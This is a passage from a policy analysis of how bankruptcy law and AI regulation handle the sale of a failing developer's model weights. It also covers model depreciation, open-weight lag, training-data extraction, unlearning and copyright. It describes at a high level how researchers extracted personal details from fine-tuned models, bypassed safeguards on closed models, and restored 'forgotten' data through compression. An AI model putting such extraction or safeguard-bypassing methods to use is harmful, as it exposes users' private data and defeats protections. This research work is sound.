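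Fines would do little to make a bankrupt developer comply. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a fine for conduct before the filing ranks behind ordinary unsecured claims, so the company might never pay it. Managers would have stronger reasons to comply if they were personally liable, but these penalties fall on the developer.

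The public might not learn of a theft. Developers of any size have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a former engineer copied a failing developer's best model, the developer would have no duty to report it as a theft until the theft injured or killed someone. New York and Illinois can fine only large developers for failing to report.

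Staff may be a better source of warnings. Illinois protects employees who handle safety incidents if they tell the state about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. These employees are likely to notice when a company stops paying for security, but a struggling company may lay them off early.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a safety team no longer exists, but an annual audit might come too late because a bankruptcy sale can be over within a few months.

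### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

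A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. A buyer that offers a finished model in Europe under its own name clearly meets the second part of this definition, but it is less clear that the buyer developed the model or had it developed. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act treats anyone who puts their own name on the product as its provider. It has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

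A buyer that changes the model substantially becomes a provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the usual threshold for a substantial change at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few buyers of a failed developer would use that much, and those that only remove a model's safeguards would need far less.

The European Commission can make a provider restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither power lets the Commission reject a new owner, and a buyer that did no business in the EU could ignore both.

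The most durable promise about security is in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect a model until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This doesn't depend on how many staff remain or whether the company is solvent. The promise doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download.

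Signing the code is voluntary, though, and a buyer that hasn't signed it hasn't agreed to its terms. A developer that did sign could require the buyer to accept the same terms in the sale contract, but a trustee trying to raise money for creditors might leave out that condition if it put off bidders.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than the state laws. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the bill is bipartisan and would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. The text of 22 July 2026 would fix several of the problems above.

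It would cover more failing developers because it measures size over the previous 36 months. A developer would count as large if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A company that spent heavily and earned little, as failing developers often do, could qualify. Theft of weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

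A large developer would have to renew its federal disclosure statement by the day it transferred a frontier model, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Officials would be notified by the closing date but would have no time to examine the buyer before the sale closed.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order when a developer's use or deployment of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Since "deploy" again includes making a model available for copying, an order could probably stop a sale. The order could apply to particular recipients, so the Secretary could bar one bidder and allow another. It could also require security measures before a sale. It would bind the developer's successors and assigns and cover versions that a buyer made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. Violators could face civil penalties of up to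 $10 million a day, and wilful violators up to ten years in prison.

With that power, a federal official could keep a dangerous model from a careless American company. But the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Weak security at a bidder might not meet that standard. An order issued before the sale would still apply to the model under its new owner. After the sale, the Secretary might have no frontier developer to address an order to, because the bill, like the state laws, defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a model or initiated its training.

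The bill could even widen the gap for buyers. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. Only in that part of the bill does "developer" include an entity that "owns" a model. A buyer that trained nothing could therefore be exempt from new state duties without being covered by the federal ones. Adding "owns" to the definition of a frontier developer would solve the problem.

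### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, six large AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "police yourselves".

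None of the reported commitments concerns the sale of a model. A diligent board might insist on checking a buyer's security, but it would lose control of the decision if a trustee replaced the managers. The accord's signatories are also among the companies least likely to fail soon, and smaller developers have made no promise under it.

The federal government reviews new frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September the White House was still keeping the framework confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. While it stays confidential, bidders and creditors can't tell whether officials expect to be told about a change of owner.

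### The regimes compared

The table assumes that a failing developer sells the weights of a capable, unpublished model as an asset, and that the buyer doesn't train it further.

| Regime | Trigger | Effect on a domestic buyer | Effect on a foreign buyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment review (CFIUS) | Foreign control of a US business, and some smaller stakes | None | The president can block the deal or attach conditions | Licences, sales of files alone and passive foreign money in US funds |
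| US export controls | Sending technology abroad | None while the files stay in the country | Needs a licence for listed companies, embargoed countries and some military uses | No general control on closed weights since May 2025, and none on published ones |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Purchase or licence of a company or asset that may threaten national security | A minister can block it or set conditions | Same | No duty to notify a sale of assets alone |
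| China's draft export controls | Export of a listed AI technology | None while the model stays in China | Must register now, and may need a licence later | Access from abroad through an app or website |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model | Probably none | Probably none | Owners that trained nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training a frontier model; disclosure on transfer | Possibly a disclosure statement | Same | The 2025 clause on recipients is gone, and officials can't reject a buyer |
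| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Training a frontier model; disclosure on transfer | Possibly a disclosure statement | Same | Safety frameworks and audits start only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Duties if it counts as the provider | Same, if it offers the model in the EU | Unclear status of a buyer that only renames a model, and the code binds only signatories |
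| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training a frontier model; imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency order could stop the sale or bind the buyer | Same | Little power over the buyer if the order comes after the sale |
| White House accord | Voluntary signature | None unless it signed | None unless it signed | No legal force and no reported term on sales |

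## Measurements of how fast a model loses value

A regulator's review can add weeks or months to a sale, and creditors will object that the model loses value while they wait. Customers may leave for a better model even though the old one works exactly as it did when it was new. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly customers switch.

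### Sales data from a model marketplace

The data come from OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers, who mostly build applications, can switch models by changing one piece of text in their code. They pay by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), at the model developer's list price plus a small fee. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a weekly record from archived copies of its pages and its official data feed. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Over that time, weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion.

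A version is one set of weights, released on a single date and sold under its own name and price. When a developer releases a new version, the old one remains a separate product for as long as customers can buy it. Its weights never change, so wear can't cause a fall in its sales.

The researchers calculated each version's weekly revenue by multiplying the tokens it handled by their prices, then divided by the revenue of all paid versions that week to get its revenue share. New versions take a few weeks to win customers, so the measurements start from the share in the fourth week. The main results concern 62 leading versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared.

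### How quickly customers leave

The typical leading version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of that starting point and three quarters within twenty. After a year it kept about 4%. Newer models from rival developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took a tenth to a third, depending on the method. Price cuts on older models explained almost none of the decline.

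Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of all paid revenue on the marketplace in early 2025. Within four weeks of its successor's release in late February, it had lost three quarters of that share, although its price never changed. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks.

How fast a model loses value depends heavily on what customers use it for. In programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic, a leading version's share of tokens halves in nine weeks. In role-play it halves in 29 weeks, and in translation it does not measurably decline over the first year. A programming agent fails when its model makes a mistake, so its users gain more from an upgrade than people chatting with a fictional character do.

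Developers keep old versions available long after most customers have stopped using them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish the retirement dates of their models, and the median model stays in service for 16 months. By the time a developer gives final notice of retirement, typically at 11 months, the version's share has fallen to about 2.5% of its peak.

### Log points, and an 80-day example

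Zhang and colleagues give their rates in log points, a unit of proportional change based on natural logarithms. If something falls by *x* log points, the fraction left is e^(−*x*), where e is about 2.718. Log points are close to ordinary percentages for small falls but not for large ones. A fall of 0.070 log points is a fall of 6.8%, but the central estimate for a version, 3.2 log points a year, leaves about 4%, a fall of 96%.

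The advantage of log points is that they add up over time. To find what remains after several weeks, multiply the weekly rate by the number of weeks and apply the formula once:

share remaining = e^(−weekly rate × weeks)

Character.AI's case was due to take about 80 days (11.4 weeks) from filing to closing. At 0.070 log points a week, the rate for leading versions across all uses, a model's share would fall by 0.80 log points in that time, to 45% of its starting level. At the role-play rate of 0.024 log points a week, it would fall by 0.27 log points, to 76%.

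| Use | Weekly rate | Left after 45 days | Left after 80 days | Left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 0.070 | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| Programming | 0.081 | 59% | 40% | 12% |
| Role-play | 0.024 | 86% | 76% | 54% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Character.AI's models lost, because the company ran a consumer app, most of its recent models started from open weights, and its users came for particular characters. The rates also measure slightly different things, since the first row covers revenue and the other two cover tokens within one type of use. The role-play figure is also uncertain, because the measured decline within 28 role-play and creative-writing applications was faster, at 0.042 a week, which would leave 62% after 80 days.

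### Why a falling share may not mean falling revenue

OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so a version could lose more than 90% of its share and still earn nearly as much as before. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned 8% less. That figure understates how much revenue old models lose, because it leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn and because OpenRouter grew faster than the industry's largest companies. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

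Creditors are paid in dollars, so the revenue figures matter more to them than the share. But a failing developer may benefit less from a growing market than a healthy one would, because new customers have little reason to build on a model whose supplier might disappear.

The marketplace also attracts customers who want to be able to switch. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move more slowly because they have to test each new model in their own systems. A developer with many such contracts would lose value more slowly than these rates suggest. The data also exclude developers' own consumer apps, where the decline is probably at least as fast because the developer usually moves everyone to the new model on release day.

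### Old models can still do what they did before

None of these rates measures a loss of capability. A model that could find serious software flaws when it was new can still find them when nobody will pay for it. Böhlen and Krishna found that once they had simplified satellite images for the older Llama 4, it distinguished mines from urban areas about as well as much more powerful models.

A fall in price can make a model easier to misuse because more buyers can afford it. A trustee also has little to gain from investigating a bidder when the model is outdated and the only offer is low.

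An old model adds little danger once anyone can download an equally capable one, so the relevant measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models between January and May 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap was the number of days since that date.

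This is a lenient test, because an open model counts as having caught up even if its score is somewhat lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all their best models.

Other methods give broadly similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind. The newest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's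 Ergo 177.

An overall score can be misleading for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

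These averages can't predict how long open models will take to match a sudden advance. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the newest closed models. A specialised model, such as one trained on private biological data, might have no open equivalent for years.

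A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Suppose a developer files for bankruptcy three months after releasing a model that leads in hacking ability, and the sale takes 80 days. The model is between five and six months old when the sale closes. If open models trail by six to seven months, the buyer has about two to six weeks before anyone can download an open model that matches it. If the developer had filed on release day, the buyer would have had about four months. Most failing developers would probably have a weaker model, since a developer with a clear lead should find investors more easily.

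### What this means for the speed of a sale

The figures partly support creditors' case for a fast sale. At the rate for all uses, a model loses about 7% of its remaining share each week. A seven-week foreign-investment review, like the one that followed court approval of A123's sale, would reduce that share by 39%, or by 15% for a role-play model.

Character.AI's running losses were probably a stronger reason to hurry than the age of its models. The company was losing about $2 million a week. Even if all $24.7 million of the winner's cash had been for the models, a week's decay would have reduced their value by about $0.6 million at the role-play rate and $1.7 million at the general rate.

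Delay does reduce the danger, however, because open models catch up. If a court delayed the sale of a leading model for six and a half months, an open model would probably have similar hacking ability by then. But at the general rate, the closed model would keep only about 14% of its original share. A leading model is worth most to creditors in the same months when a careless buyer could do the most harm with it. A court could hardly wait for the danger to pass without losing most of the sale price, so a useful review would have to examine the buyer quickly.

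### What lenders can expect to recover

A lender that treats a model like ordinary software will overvalue it. After one year, software keeps between 45% and 67% of its value under the three-to-five-year lifespan used in the US national accounts, while a leading model version keeps about 4% of its revenue share.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the value of a version's future sales four weeks after launch, discounting future income at 10% a year. Those sales are worth about 0.4 years of revenue at the current rate if the market doesn't grow, and 0.65 years if it grows about 4.5-fold a year. A version bringing in $20 million a year at that point would have future sales worth $8 million to $13 million, before subtracting the cost of running it.

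A careful lender would make only a small, short-term loan against a model that loses value quickly, or would also require a claim on the developer's other property. If the developer missed a payment, the lender would want to sell the model at once. Outside bankruptcy, it can often do so without a judge approving the buyer, so a rapid loss of value increases the pressure to sell where there is the least scrutiny.

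### Why staff can be worth more than weights

A developer also has the means to make its next model, including data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained base models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the value of this capability falls by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39% to 50%. At those rates, it halves in 12 to 17 months, compared with about 11 weeks for a model version at the central rate.

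This estimate is based on 47 occasions when a release improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. On average, the advantage shrank by about 60% over the next year. The evidence is limited, and one of the main estimates has a 90% range from 0.17 to 1.42 log points. The evidence also comes from companies that were still operating, whereas a failing developer whose engineers have left may lose much of its capability in a few weeks.

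The difference helps explain why larger firms hire a struggling developer's team and only license its models. Disney's opening budget for Character.AI set aside nine times as much for employees as for the company, which fits the same pattern. A buyer who gets only the weights has one version that is already losing customers, without the team that can produce the next one. By the study's formula, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its market share within a year.

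The training data, code and internal records that employees leave behind can be sold in bankruptcy, and they may hold their value longer than the weights.

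## Experiments on whether training data can be recovered or removed from weights

A court can exclude records from a sale but still let the buyer have the model trained on them, as may happen with the accounts of Character.AI's younger users. Excluding the accounts fully protects those users only if nobody can extract their words or personal details from the weights. Researchers have studied such extraction most closely with books.

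### What "memorised" means

A model has memorised a text if its weights hold enough information to reproduce it. Researchers can't yet find that information by inspecting the weights, so they give the model the start of a passage and check whether it would continue with the original words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated titles that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

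They worked through each book in small steps. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability *p* that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 tokens right only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this probability, *p*, was at least 0.1%.

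They ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, to check that chance alone couldn't reach this threshold. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations scored less than a trillionth of the threshold.

Some published figures rest on much weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of fine-tuned commercial models, reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The models were also prompted with detailed plot summaries, which may have supplied some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the study found some genuine matches hundreds of words long. Cooper published the criticism because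 people planning lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

### How much the results vary

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much of two books each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at two levels of reliability.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1 try in 100 | *Harry Potter*, at least 1 try in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1 try in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1 try in 2 |
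|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Models of similar size from different developers also memorised different amounts. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

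The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. In the most extreme case, the model generated the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from a few words of its first line.

Tests that extract popular books from models probably overstate the risk to a typical chatbot user, because training data contains many copies and quotations of those books, whereas a private conversation may appear only once. But a model that reproduces almost none of its training data may still reproduce a few people's records.

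### Personal details in fine-tuned models

Experiments on fine-tuning are closer to Character.AI's recent practice of adapting open models. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took medical and legal questions from Reddit, extended them into longer conversations and added invented personal details. They fine-tuned models on the conversations, then tried to recover each person's email address, city and date of birth. An attempt succeeded if the right answer was among the 50 best guesses.

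Using only a person's name, researchers recovered 15.9% of email addresses from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medical conversations. The model could already guess 7.9% before fine-tuning, because people often base their addresses on their names. Fine-tuning raised the recovery rate for cities from 11.1% to 15.7%. The rate for dates of birth stayed below 3% in every test.

The risk grew when the attacker also had the person's conversation with the personal details removed. The success rate for recovering cities then rose from 8.0% before fine-tuning to 22.6% after it. A buyer that receives anonymised chats along with the model would be in the same position, so anonymising them may not be enough to protect the people in them if the model was trained on the originals.

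Larger models generally leaked more. Fine-tuning also raised the recovery rate for email addresses from 5.5% to 13.2% in Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the researchers could access that model only through an online interface.

Repetition also makes training data easier to recover, at least when a model learns to produce the personal details itself. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into training data between 1 and 50 times. Two of their four small models reproduced at least half of the items that appeared ten times. A third model reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did.

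Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between repetition and extraction in German hospital records. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. This may be because patients' names appeared in the models' training inputs but not in the outputs they were trained to produce. Fine-tuning had mixed effects. Given the first letter of each name as a hint, a 1-billion-parameter model produced 91 correct names after fine-tuning, up from 25 before, but the number of distinct people named stayed at 15. An 8-billion-parameter model produced fewer correct names after fine-tuning than before.

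Booking assistants carry a different risk because they keep a structured summary of each customer's request. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated many possible summaries and checked the most promising ones against the training data. Without hints, up to 67% of individual details, such as names, and up to 26% of complete summaries matched the training data. When the researchers already knew part of a summary, the highest rates were 100% for details and just over 70% for complete summaries. These percentages measure how often guesses were right, not how much of the training data was recovered. The researchers could not extract customers' original messages, which the assistants had never learned to write.

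Most of these tests assumed an outsider who could only send requests to the model. A buyer would have the weights and could test them without limits or filters. It might also know from the customer accounts it had bought whose data to look for.

Results were mixed for differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from models trained this way, even after 50 repetitions, though some models became less useful. Szep and colleagues found that it worked well in some settings, but training was unstable and results varied substantially between runs. Methods they applied after fine-tuning, such as teaching the model to prefer text with personal details masked, generally gave more consistent results. A bankruptcy trustee could try those methods on a finished model, but a developer has to use differential privacy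 during training.

### Making a finished model forget

Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They usually train the model a little further to stop it reproducing that data. Many methods pass their initial tests but fail when someone compresses the model.

To run models on cheaper hardware, companies often compress them by storing each weight less precisely. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods for making a model forget training data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Compression to 8 bits per weight did not undo the forgetting, but at 4 bits the model recovered content it had seemed to forget. No existing method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. A buyer who compressed a model to cut running costs could therefore restore deleted material by accident.

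*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why compressing a model can restore content it was made to forget. Common forgetting methods change each weight by roughly a millionth, while the steps between the values available at 4 bits are hundreds of times larger, so rounding to those values erases most of the changes. The paper cites earlier work in which compression restored up to 83% of the forgotten content.

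Newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model's word-for-word recall of books it was meant to forget stayed very low after 4-bit compression. With news articles, recall rose slightly, and the model also regained some knowledge of what the articles said. However, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that audits with full access to the weights recovered private information after unlearning, although they recovered nothing in some settings.

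The alternative is to train the model again without the records.

| Approach | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the records | All of the original training, or only the fine-tuning if the records entered at that stage | High, if nobody overlooks another copy of the records in the data |
| Forgetting method | A short period of extra training, plus tests | Lower, because content may return after compression or under a better test |
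| Filter on the model's answers | Usually the lowest | None against a buyer, who can remove the filter |

None of these studies estimates the cost of retraining, but it depends heavily on when the records entered the training process. Furukawa and Oprea ran all their experiments on three high-end chips, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. A company that had fine-tuned an open model of that size could afford to start again from the public weights. A developer that had included the records when training a large private model might have to repeat most of its original spending, which a bankrupt company could rarely afford.

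Making a model forget training data might not satisfy a court, even if it works perfectly. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unlawful copying is complete once it happens, so later changes to the model can't undo it, even if its answers exactly match those of a model retrained without the data. On that view, forgetting may reduce the harm to the people in the data but wouldn't remove the grounds for an order to destroy the model.

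### Whether weights contain a copy

If a model can reproduce a copyrighted book, its weights may legally contain a copy of that book, whether or not copyright protects the weights themselves. In that case, anyone who copies the model, including the buyer, also copies the book, even if nobody ever asks the model for it.

Authorities disagree about whether model weights contain copies of training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights to be a fixed copy, but American courts have not decided the question. They have generally rejected the broader claim that a model infringes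 a book's copyright simply because the developer trained it on the book.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily someone can extract a text from the model. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. If a text appears only once in thousands of attempts, they think the model is creating a new copy, not reproducing one it already contained. They compare this to a word processor, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain them all. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

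Scholars on both sides reject that middle position. Utsunomiya and colleagues would count weights as a copy if any technical method can recover the text, however hard it is. Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction doesn't prove that the weights hold a copy. They liken it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognisable image appears only after further processing. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate system draws the picture from a scan, whereas the model produces the text itself. Their reply is strong when a few opening words yield a whole book, but weaker when the tester has to supply long stretches of the original.

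Stober and Dornis (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that memorisation raises copyright problems of its own, even if American fair use or the European exception for text and data mining covers the training.

Whether weights contain copies of training data matters to a buyer because a bankruptcy sale order may not protect it from claims over what it does after the sale. If the weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, the buyer could infringe copyright by moving them to a new server. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. A buyer that keeps the weights private and blocks the model from outputting copied text could argue that its use is fair or that the copying is trivial. Publishing the weights would be riskier, because each download could count as another copy.

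A buyer can check a model for particular books before bidding. Each of Cooper and colleagues' experiments took roughly three hours on a single graphics processor, so a buyer with enough hardware could test a few hundred important titles in days. It could not check all of the training data this way.

### Closed models that no outsider has tested

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes that when a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders have no reliable record against which to judge what a model has memorised. Results from other models are a poor substitute, because models trained on the same books can differ greatly in what they memorise.

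Closed models can memorise books too. Lemley and Cooper describe tests in which researchers extracted large amounts of copyrighted text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without bypassing the models' safeguards. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards to extract such text from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test through a public service measures the filters as well as the weights, so extracting little text that way is only weak evidence that a buyer of the weights could extract little too.

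A failed search doesn't prove that the data is gone, since researchers using new methods keep finding text that older methods missed. None of these experiments used intimate conversations from a companion chatbot, so they don't show how likely anyone is to recover Character.AI users' chats. An examiner with both the weights and the original records could test for particular conversations before a sale. If the company deletes the records first, the examiner will have nothing to compare the model's answers with, and removing the conversations from the model will also be harder.

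## Whether firms short of money take less care: theory, other industries and leaked models

Guarding a model's files and testing the model for traces of users' chats both cost money, and turning away a questionable buyer can cost more than either. A developer running out of cash may therefore do less of all three.

A developer short of money might cut its security budget, which would make it easier for an outsider to steal the weights. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs might copy the files before they leave. Managers might accept a buyer or customer they would have refused in better times, and that transfer could be legal. Serious harm would follow only if the model could do something dangerous that freely available models can't, and if the new holder misused it or guarded it badly. A new owner can retrain a model and doesn't have to keep its safeguards.

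The law firm Baker Donelson writes that distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff, but it gives no figures. Economists have studied the same problem for decades in industries that record accidents.

### Why a firm with few assets may take less care

A company can't pay more than it has, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability as if it cost only $30,000. The less a firm owns, the less it gains by preventing harm to other people, and below a certain level of assets it takes no care at all.

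Suppose the theft of a developer's model would cause $100 million of harm, for which the developer would be liable. Without a security programme, the chance of theft is 5% a year. A programme costing $2 million a year would reduce it to 1%. The programme prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. The developer, however, compares the cost with its own expected saving:

saving = fall in probability × the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller

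| Developer's assets | Expected saving per year | Does it pay to buy the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4% × $100 million = $4 million | Yes |
| $60 million | 4% × $60 million = $2.4 million | Yes |
| $30 million | 4% × $30 million = $1.2 million | No |

The developer stops buying the programme once its assets fall below $50 million, although the danger to everyone else hasn't changed.

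The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. The programme would then remove the developer's whole 5% risk of having to pay, rather than four fifths of it, and would be worth buying for a developer with assets as low as $40 million. Shavell likewise found that negligence rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply, finds instead that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, as security does. Theory therefore doesn't settle which rule would make a financially weak developer more careful.

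Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a firm with $30 million insures fully against a $100 million liability, 70% of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Many such firms will not buy insurance. Those that buy it may become less careful, unless the insurer can check their precautions and charge accordingly.

The argument also depends on courts making a developer pay for what a thief does with its model. If they would not, even a rich developer would have little to fear from liability. Developers would then guard their weights mainly to protect their own income, and losing assets would have less effect on how much care they take.

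### Gambles and unpaid bills

Owners of a nearly insolvent company also have a reason to take bad bets. For example, if a developer with $18 million in assets and $20 million in debts closes today, its creditors get $18 million and its shareholders get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model without finishing the safety tests. Doing so might have a 40% chance of raising the company's value to $30 million and a 60% chance of reducing it to $5 million.

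On average the gamble leaves $15 million, $3 million less than closing would. But the shareholders would receive $10 million if it succeeded, so the gamble is worth $4 million to them on average. The creditors' expected payment falls from $18 million to $11 million. Anyone harmed by the untested model would bear a further loss not included in these figures.

A firm may also neglect safety because it has no cash, even if its managers want to spend more on it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that spending on safety pays off slowly and in ways that are hard to measure. A manager who can't afford both this month's cloud bill and a security audit can see the consequences of not paying the bill sooner and more clearly than those of skipping the audit.

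### Pressures towards more care

Court supervision, by contrast, makes a desperate gamble harder. In the Character.AI case, it forced the lead bidder to disclose its backer. But supervision begins only when the company files for bankruptcy, and the worst cuts may come in the months before, when managers are still hoping for a rescue.

Creditors also want to keep the weights secret, but only as far as the expected sale price justifies the cost. If a model would sell for $10 million, cutting the risk of a leak by four percentage points is worth $400,000 to them. They would not pay for the $2 million programme in the example above, even though it would prevent $4 million of expected harm.

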